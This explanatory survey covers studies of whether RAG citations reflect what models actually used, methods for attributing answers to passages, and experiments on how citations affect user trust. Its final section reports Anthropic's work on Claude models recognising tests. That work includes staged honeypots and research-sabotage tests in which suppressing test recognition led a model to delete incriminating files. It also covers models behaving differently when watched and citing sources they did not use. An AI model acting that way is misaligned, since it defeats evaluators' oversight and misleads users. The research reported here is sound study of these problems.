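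In that test, a model should cite a supporting document even if it could have answered from memory, because the citation is meant to help the reader check the claim. Wallat and colleagues think a citation should show where the information came from, so they argue that a statement from memory should have no citation or name "model memory" as its source.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

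Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it questions people had typed into a search engine, each with five Wikipedia passages. When they asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then took a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added "Carl Weathers" to the end, and included it with the original five. The model gave the same answer and again cited passages 1 and 2, but it also cited the Nixon passage.

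The model had already given the same answer without the Nixon passage, so the answer can't have come from it. The passage also doesn't support the answer, because it never mentions the film. The researchers repeated the test with three kinds of passage.

| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Tests | Tests in which the same statement came back | Citations of the planted passage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
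| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The shares cover only the tests in which the model produced the original statement again, because the other tests had no matching citation to compare. If the researchers had divided by the total number of tests, the shares would have been at least 9, 39 and 35 per cent.

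### Whether a planted phrase proves post-rationalisation

These results show that Command-R+ sometimes cites a passage just because it contains the right words, but not that it answered from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model could have taken the actor's name from passages 1 and 2 and then cited every passage that contained it. In that case, only the citation of the Nixon passage would be unfaithful.

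Planting a phrase might also turn a passage into some evidence for the answer. A passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" at least hints at it, which may be one reason the model cited relevant passages so much more often than random ones. To check this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model some of the planted passages on their own. It produced the original statement in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 30 to 40 per cent when given only passages it had originally cited. Most planted passages therefore didn't contain enough to produce the answer. But the figure for the original passages is surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's wording changes a good deal whenever its input does.

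Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to give exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

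They also measured how often the model cites the same passage without any planted words, a comparison the first study lacked. For random passages this happened in 17 of 7,625 cases, so nearly all of the effect comes from the planted words. For retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited, the comparison figure is zero by design, because removing the phrase restores the original input. Planting a phrase in these passages moved the citation for 9 to 15 per cent of claims in three sets of Wikipedia questions, but for only 3 per cent in a fourth set based on web pages.

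Comparing results with and without the planted phrase matters most for passages that the model already cites for something else. If researchers count a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cites 79 to 90 per cent of these passages with the phrase and 100 per cent without it, because the researchers chose passages that it had already cited. The first figure would look alarming on its own. Wallat and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only citations attached to the planted statement.

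The gap between 57 per cent for Command-R+ and at most 15 per cent for Qwen may partly come from the citation format. Command-R+ often cited several passages for one statement, so it could add the planted passage without dropping any others, whereas Qwen had to replace its original citation. The two groups also used different prompts and different rules for excluding cases.

Khan and Bhuyan mention a more charitable explanation of their results. A model told to answer only from the passages may be following that instruction when it cites an unrelated passage that has had parts of the answer pasted into it. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits. Neither study measured what share of citations are unfaithful in ordinary use, where nobody alters the passages this way.

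Training a model to give correct answers doesn't seem to make it cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the questions about web pages. The experiment could easily have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

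### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues studied where a model's answer came from rather than how it chose its citations. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages the model was given. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false number and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it was using the passages. If it gave the original number, which was no longer anywhere in its input, it was using parametric memory, meaning what it had learned in training. They left out questions that themselves contained the number, and discarded most answers that gave both numbers or neither.

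For example, researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages they gave Qwen2.5-7B. The model still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone, the model answered 29 June 1967, which is absurd but did come from the passages it cited.

They tested six models on 800 factual questions each.

| Model | Answers from memory | Answers the test could classify | Rate | 95% interval |
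|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

In the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, though most of the evidence for this comes from the two smallest models and the largest. Llama-3.1-8B did so more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so size isn't the only factor. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from memory included a citation.

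The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an impossible date is sensible, so the test partly measures how implausible the false date is. Abbas and colleagues consider the smallest change the fairest test, so 4.6 and 8.5 per cent are better estimates for these two models than the headline figures. The prompt also affected the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 5.4 per cent with no sample answers in the prompt and 12.6 per cent with four.

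In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's cases, the output repeated the false number but also included the real one and a comment questioning the source. For instance, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the output gave that year with a note that the dates seemed unusually high. The researchers counted such answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3 to 20 per cent.

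An earlier version of the test had a serious flaw: the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage might give the year as 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that read 2016 in the title would seem to have remembered it. The researchers found the flaw when people checking a sample of the results disagreed with the automatic labels. Editing the titles as well, and dropping questions that gave the number away, cut the rate from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

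The corrected test could not classify about a fifth of the cases. It also works only for answers that contain a number, and numbers are much less common in long explanations than in short factual answers. The advice about ibuprofen and lisinopril, for example, has no number to change. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and a trend within one model family is weak evidence about those larger models.

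### Why checking for support misses the problem

Developers often check citations with a second model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support scores identify answers that a model gave from memory rather than from the passages. They measured this by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from memory gets a lower support score than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. A perfect checker scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, so it did no better than chance. Three other checkers were not much better.

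The researchers attribute this to the model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with what it has written. This is a good argument about ordinary passages, which can support a claim whether or not the model used them.

But the argument doesn't explain this experiment's result, because the researchers removed the original number from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the number in the answer, compared with 96.5 per cent of the cited answers from the passages. A program that searched the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker didn't detect the contradiction, and on average it gave answers from memory higher support scores. The experiment therefore shows that these checkers can miss a wrong date, a separate weakness that better software could fix.

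### Why the two tests give different rates

Wallat and colleagues found rates of 12 to 57 per cent and Abbas and colleagues 1.2 to 15.7 per cent, but the two tests measure different things. Suppose a model takes its warning about ibuprofen from a health service's page and then cites every page that contains the word "kidneys". It would do badly on a test that plants phrases, because it cites by matching words, but well on one that changes facts, because it used the health service's page. A model that answers from memory and cites only pages that state the whole warning would get the opposite results. Wallat and colleagues also got their highest rates under conditions designed to provoke bad citations.

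Changing a fact in the retrieved passages may underestimate how much a model relies on memory in ordinary use. Of the claims that Abbas and colleagues could classify for Qwen2.5-7B, 220 involved a number that the model could also produce without the passages. For 191 of these, it followed the edited passages. That doesn't prove that the passages caused the original answers, because either source would have been enough before the edit, and the model may rely on memory unless the passages contradict it. Well-known medical advice can usually come from either source too, since the model has probably seen it many times in training and the retrieved page repeats it.

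### Looking inside a model as it cites

*Activation patching* tests which parts of a model affect a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the model on two inputs that lead to different behaviour, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the behaviour changes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used it to study citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

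In one run, the model received the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question asking for Uganda's capital. In the other, it received the same question with an irrelevant document of similar form. The instructions told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the answer, the model could either open a square bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference by subtracting the score for the full stop from the score for the bracket. They then calculated the effect of each patch:

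effect = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one set of activations from the first run into the second raises the preference to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, or half of the difference between the two runs.

Some of the most important activations were at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but copying the activations at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that early layers mark an entity that appears in both the document and the question, and that later layers use this mark when the model adds a citation. Many components contribute to the citing behaviour. Disrupting one in layer 15 removed more than 60 per cent of it, but no single component could restore most of it.

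The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. The researchers take this as a sign that the model may choose its citations with a shallow name-matching rule that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. If so, a model could remember that Kampala is Uganda's capital and cite the document only because it mentions Uganda.

The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. The irrelevant documents were about other entities, so the model could tell the two kinds apart by matching names alone. A document about Uganda's coffee exports would have been a harder test, because a model that only matched names would cite it as a source for Uganda's capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how separate the two processes are. They patched one fairly small model, using prompts with a single document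 and one sentence pattern.

Experiments confirmed that the identified components affect citing. Strengthening them restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations in the simple prompts, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening them raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent, so almost all answers still had the wrong set of citations.

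### Measuring the influence of each passage

Other methods ignore the model's own citations and measure how much each passage affected the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random selections of sentences from the input and calculates how probable the original answer still is each time. It then fits a simple formula that gives each sentence a score, so that the scores of the sentences left in the input add up to a prediction of the answer's probability. The formula expresses this probability, p, as *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a sum of scores can go above 1 or below 0 but a probability can't.

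Here is an invented example with two passages, A and B. The percentages are the probability of the original answer.

| Passages in the input | A matters most | A and B say the same thing | The answer comes from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| A only | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| B only | 27% | 88% | 88% |
| Neither | 12% | 12% | 88% |
| Score for A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Score for B | 1 | 2 | 0 |

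A simpler method that removes one passage at a time would find no influence in the middle column, because the remaining passage is enough to produce the answer. ContextCite also removes both passages together, so it gives each a score above zero. In the last column, where the passages make no difference, both scores are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such scores to reveal when a model answered from memory.

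Real inputs have far more parts, but usually only a few affect a given statement, so ContextCite needs relatively few tests. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for an input of 98 sentences. ContextCite's scores predicted the effect of further removals better than several alternatives did. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the input and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95 per cent of the time.

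*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called MIRAGE, which compares the model's predictions for each token in the answer with and without the retrieved passages. If the probability of the word "weaken" fell from 90 per cent with the passages to 30 per cent without them, the passages clearly mattered for that word, whereas a fall to 85 per cent would mean they mattered little. For the tokens whose predictions changed most, MIRAGE then uses gradients to find the words in the passages that most affected the prediction, and cites the passages that contain them.

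In one example, the model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, but the passage it cited explained how to stop an alarm that was already sounding. A program that checks whether passages support an answer approved the citation, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues also compared MIRAGE with human judgements and found 79 to 87 per cent agreement, depending on the settings. However, the people had judged whether a passage supported the answer. Their agreement shows that MIRAGE usually finds suitable passages, but it is little evidence of whether the model used them.

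Both methods have trouble identifying whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on the claims from Qwen2.5-7B, and it scored 0.507, about the same as guessing. With only 35 answers from memory, the true figure could be from 0.41 to 0.61, but even 0.61 would be poor. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer, and that the model can often still give the same answer from another passage or from memory. A small drop in probability therefore doesn't show which source the model used.

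The researchers tested a comparison much like MIRAGE's first step, though they didn't run MIRAGE itself. They measured how the model's predictions for the disputed number changed when it had the passages. This worked best of the methods they tried, with an average score of 0.79 across the six models. A real system wouldn't know which number to examine, and when the researchers searched the whole answer for the most suspicious one, the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

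Even the better score is limited, because the comparison detects whether the model could have given the number without the passages, not whether it did. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have produced from memory, the score was only 0.65. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports the same difficulty in another test. When the passages overlapped with what the model had learned in training, every method performed close to chance at telling which of the two the model had used.

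A developer could still use such a score to mark suspicious citations for the reader. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, at most 45 per cent of the marked claims would have come from memory, so most warnings would be false alarms. The warnings could still be worthwhile if a missed case does much more harm than an unnecessary check. For Qwen2.5-14B, if a missed case counts as five times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy would cut total harm by 46 per cent, but it would put a warning on about a third of the claims.

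## Experiments on how citations and examples affect users

Most people who read a cited answer can't tell whether the model used the source, but the citation may still affect what they believe and do. Some researchers test this by asking people how much they trust an answer, others by checking whether people reach the right decision, and a few by asking people to predict what the model will do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, lists 13 measures of reliance alone.

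A citation can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril and links to a health service's page that warns about the combination. Someone who doesn't open the link may trust the answer more because the link is there. Someone who reads the warning will make a better decision but will learn little about the chatbot, and still couldn't say whether it would make the same mistake about naproxen, a similar painkiller.

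### Whether citations raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant links, found by a web search on the finished answer, and others got links from other participants' questions. ChatGPT had not used any of the links to produce its answers.

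Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The estimated rise for random citations was 0.27 points smaller, at about 0.13. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, but they didn't directly test the difference between random citations and none.

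The average trust gap of 0.27 points between relevant and random links is hard to explain. Both kinds of link appeared as small numbers, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over one. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 per cent. If links affected trust only when people looked at them, trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly 3 points to produce the gap. But answers whose random links people had checked averaged 7.55, and trust did not fall in the answers that followed. Differences between the groups of people are a more likely cause. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the estimates look more certain than they are.

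People who checked a citation gave lower trust ratings, but they chose whether to check. They may have lost trust because of what they saw, or checked because they already had doubts. When people had checked an answer's random links, they trusted it no more than an answer without citations.

A much larger experiment supports the main finding. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults and measured trust with five questions on accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. Reference links significantly raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The effect was significant for inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six topics, which included vaccines and healthcare.

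Source icons had less effect in an experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). In June 2025, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Before learning whether the answer was right, people who saw source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who saw a confidence percentage (0.16 standard deviations), but not significantly more than people who saw neither. Nobody could open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing the icons.

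People were also poor at spotting mistakes. Across all three subjects, they rated wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and right ones 3.78. One wrong answer gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Once Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were right, which nobody does in ordinary use, the icons and confidence ratings no longer affected trust, and correctness changed it by 1.9 standard deviations.

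Studies in which people vote on competing answers offer mixed evidence on whether they notice bad citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compare two answers from AI search systems, irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In *SciArena* (2025), where the questions are about scientific literature, voters preferred citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer citations from more varied sources and marked answers down when the citations didn't match the reference list. People who vote on scientific questions may check citations more carefully, but none of these studies assigned citations at random.

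Users don't check most of the references that AI assistants give them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a study of several current assistants, users checked references most often with ChatGPT, but hovered over only about 22 per cent of them and clicked on about 12 per cent. They were still highly satisfied with the answers.

### Whether sources improve decisions

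People's trust in a language model can change without changing how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links each claim in an answer about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they had these links, but relied on its answers about as much.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured people's decisions directly. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided and asked participants not to search the web themselves.

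| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But even when the AI was wrong, people with sources were more confident in their final answers, about two-thirds of which were wrong. An experiment that measured only confidence would have missed the benefit of the sources.

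Kim and colleagues got a better result than the trust experiments might suggest, partly because their sources were real and mostly accurate. Their questions also had right answers, whereas Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked only for opinions. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because those who clicked were more careful.

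The best design depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right half the time, as in the experiment, the figures imply that people would get 52.6 per cent of questions right with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with sources and an explanation. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, they would get 69.2 per cent right with sources alone and 74.2 per cent with both. The two designs work equally well when the AI is right about 57 per cent of the time, assuming that people's behaviour doesn't change with the AI's accuracy. When the AI is accurate, adding an explanation improves the average result but makes people more likely to accept the remaining errors.

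Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found the same problem with an older version of ChatGPT. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, with 16 people in each of five conditions. People were right 59 per cent of the time without help, 73 per cent with ten passages from Wikipedia and 74 per cent with ChatGPT's explanation, which took less than half as long to read. When the explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for people who read the passages. People shown both were right 43 per cent of the time, so the passages did not reliably protect them from a bad explanation. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so people who accepted all of them would have done better than the average in both the passage group and the explanation group.

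Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages chosen by BM25, and the third had an explanation from a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
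|---|---|---|---|
| Time per fact | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. If exactly 30 per cent of the facts were wrong, the share of wrong facts that people caught is (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6, which is about 81 per cent with passages, 74 per cent with the full article and 41 per cent with explanations. However, people who used passages also rejected about 16 per cent of the correct facts, compared with 2 per cent in the explanation group.

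The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Explanations might have done better if the model had been told to look for errors. The passages were not written to justify the answers, although BM25 selected them because they shared words with the answers.

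### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Experts can also be misled by AI answers that cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, mostly specialists. Each physician answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 mistakes but replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones.

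Physicians changed their answers more often when a source seemed to support the AI's answer. When the AI was right and a physician was wrong, the physician switched to the right answer in 77 per cent of cases with apparent support and 34 per cent without it. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support and 23 of 25 without it.

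Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with so few cases. Cause and effect are less clear because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have rated them more generously. Everyone saw sources, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the answer. A randomised comparison of supportive and unsupportive sources for the same wrong answer would better isolate the effect of the sources.

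Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a different kind of citation. When their chatbot states a figure about visitors to a shopping website, the reader can hover over the figure to see the filters and calculations that produced it. In one experiment with 90 people, where every claim was correct, claims seemed more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another experiment with 90 people, where some claims were wrong, the wrong claims seemed less accurate with the citations than with program code or no explanation.

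The software records each step as it runs, so these citations, unlike links to web pages, show where a number came from. But the record covers only the calculations, not why the model chose that analysis or wording.

### Explaining a prediction with similar cases

Retrieval can also explain a prediction by showing the reader similar cases from the training data. A developer can run every training case through the model and save the activations from one of its later layers as an embedding. The software does the same for the new case, then displays the training cases with the nearest embeddings. These are the cases the model processes most similarly to the new one, at the layer chosen. Embeddings from a separate model would instead reflect similarity in that model's processing. Neither method shows that the retrieved cases caused the prediction.

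The format in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives two neighbours, each with its correct label and the model's prediction. The cases in this example are invented, and the model uses census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000.

| Case | Model's prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| New case: nurse, 38, with a degree | Over $50,000 | Unknown |
| Neighbour: nurse, 41, with a degree | Over $50,000 | Under $50,000 |
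| Neighbour: teacher, 36, with a degree | Over $50,000 | Under $50,000 |

The model was wrong about both neighbours, so a reader has good reason to doubt its prediction for the new case. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that such double errors were a strong warning to participants. Examples also interfered less with people's own judgement than feature-based explanations, which show how much each fact, such as age or education, counted towards a prediction. People shown examples were better at knowing when to rely on the AI. But part of this advantage may come from seeing the model's past mistakes, which feature-based explanations don't show. A fairer comparison would give both groups the model's record on similar cases.

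Examples can mislead as well. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also found that people relied on the AI more appropriately with examples than with feature-based explanations. However, people who saw examples were worse at sticking to their own correct judgements than people who saw the AI's suggestion with no explanation. This resembles what happened to the physicians, since a convincing example makes people more likely to accept advice, whether it is good or bad.

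*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared two aids for classifying pictures, the nearest training images and *attribution maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's output. The maps helped people no more than the training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people working with the AI and its maps did worse than the AI alone. Researchers often rate such maps with automatic scores, but these were a poor guide to how well people did with the maps.

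### Whether people can predict the model

None of these citation experiments asked people to predict what the model would do. Researchers call a model *simulatable* if people can do this. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two tests. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output for an input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. For the census model, they might be asked whether its prediction would change if the nurse had no degree.

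Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both tests to compare five kinds of explanation for models that classify text or tables of data. Most had no clear benefit. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, helped with tables. A method based on *prototypes*, or typical cases, helped people predict the effect of a change to the input. This is some evidence that people can learn about a model from examples, but it doesn't show that nearest neighbours from a large training set would also help.

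Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not predict which ones helped. People could compare the explanation with the model's behaviour and still couldn't judge how much they had learned from it. This differs from the citation experiments, where trust often rose without any check on the facts.

A newer method, used in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, replaces the human participant with a language model. This makes large tests easier to run, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the model can make predictions without using the explanation. A correct prediction from the model is therefore weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

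Users can also make good decisions while misunderstanding how the model works. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and many thought its answers at least partly described how it had reached them. One said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation", explaining that it implied the information came from that source. Opening the source wouldn't correct that impression.

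## What documents and retrieval can show of internal reasoning

A model card records test results and a search returns related text, so neither shows the computation behind an answer. A model that has learned how ibuprofen affects lisinopril could have the same card and search results as a model that warns about almost every pair of drugs.

This argument applies to what cards and indexes usually contain, but they could contain more. A developer can measure a model's activations and report the results in a card, and anyone with the weights can build an index of internal features. The evidence then comes from other methods, and the value of the card or index depends on those methods. Such reporting is still rare. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of five leading models and noted interpretability studies only for Anthropic's Claude 4.5.

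### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

One of Anthropic's main uses for internal measurements has been to check its own tests. Claude models rarely do anything harmful once they have written that a situation looks like a test, so a low rate of misbehaviour reported in a card might partly reflect how the model acts when it knows it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Sonnet 4.5 called out its testers or refused to answer about 13 per cent of the time, much more often than earlier models.

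Leaving out those conversations isn't enough, because a model may register the signs of a test without writing about them. Researchers can't simply ask the model either, because the question "Does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of one, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers therefore examined activations. One of their methods compares two prompts. The first tells the model that it is in a simulated conversation for testing, and the second that it is in a conversation with a user. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first leaves a list of numbers, or *vector*, that represents the difference:

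v = a(test) − a(conversation)

If a model had only two activations, with values (3, 1) for the test prompt and (1, 1) for the other prompt, v would be the difference, (2, 0). To suppress recognition, the researchers subtract a multiple of v from the activations at every token. Subtracting v once from (2.5, 4) gives (0.5, 4). If the model then behaves worse, whatever v represents was probably helping it behave well.

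Other vectors came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate program that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding a few features from a very large set. The researchers compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the finished one and found that features they had labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities" had become more active on staged tests of misconduct.

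They then suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time, while the model worked through 100 *honeypots*, staged situations in which it could gain by doing something wrong. They repeated the experiment on two other tests.

| Test | Replies that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions by the older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
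| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing ten random features on the honeypots produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase in those actions. In one honeypot, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and wrote nothing about a test. With a testing vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

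The figure of 8 to 9 per cent was the highest of 14 results, and most of the others were between 0 and 5 per cent. With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 9 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 16 per cent, so the honeypots can't show that Sonnet 4.5 would still do better than Sonnet 4 without recognition. The research sabotage test is better evidence of a real improvement. The researchers also chose the strength of the suppression by trial and error, and the suppression might have damaged the model's reasoning. Anthropic concluded that recognition accounts for part of the improvement over earlier models but not all of it, which seems fair.

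Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on any honeypots, and its card for the model reports that suppression had a weaker effect. The control was also less reassuring. In simulated conversations, suppressing random features had a similar effect to suppressing recognition, though a smaller one. On tests of deception and sycophancy, the random features sometimes changed scores by as much as the chosen ones. Scores on biology questions didn't change significantly, so that test gave no sign that the model was hiding its ability.

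In April 2026, Anthropic tried to count how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers trained an earlier version of the model to summarise what the activations at one token represent. In simulated conversations that tested alignment, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed signs of recognition, usually only in the summaries, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from coding sessions inside Anthropic showed any signs of recognition.

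That gap suggests the summaries detect something real. But the coding sessions were also less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic warns that high-stakes work could set off more false alarms. A second method, which compared contrasting prompts, agreed only weakly with the summaries, so 7.6 per cent is a rough figure. Suppressing recognition made an early version of the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

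Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers pushed the activations of several open models towards or away from test recognition. Pushing them towards recognition made the models carry out harmful hypothetical tasks more often. On tasks with real data the effect varied, and pushing Qwen3 away from recognition doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks. Readers therefore can't apply the same correction for test recognition to every developer's scores.

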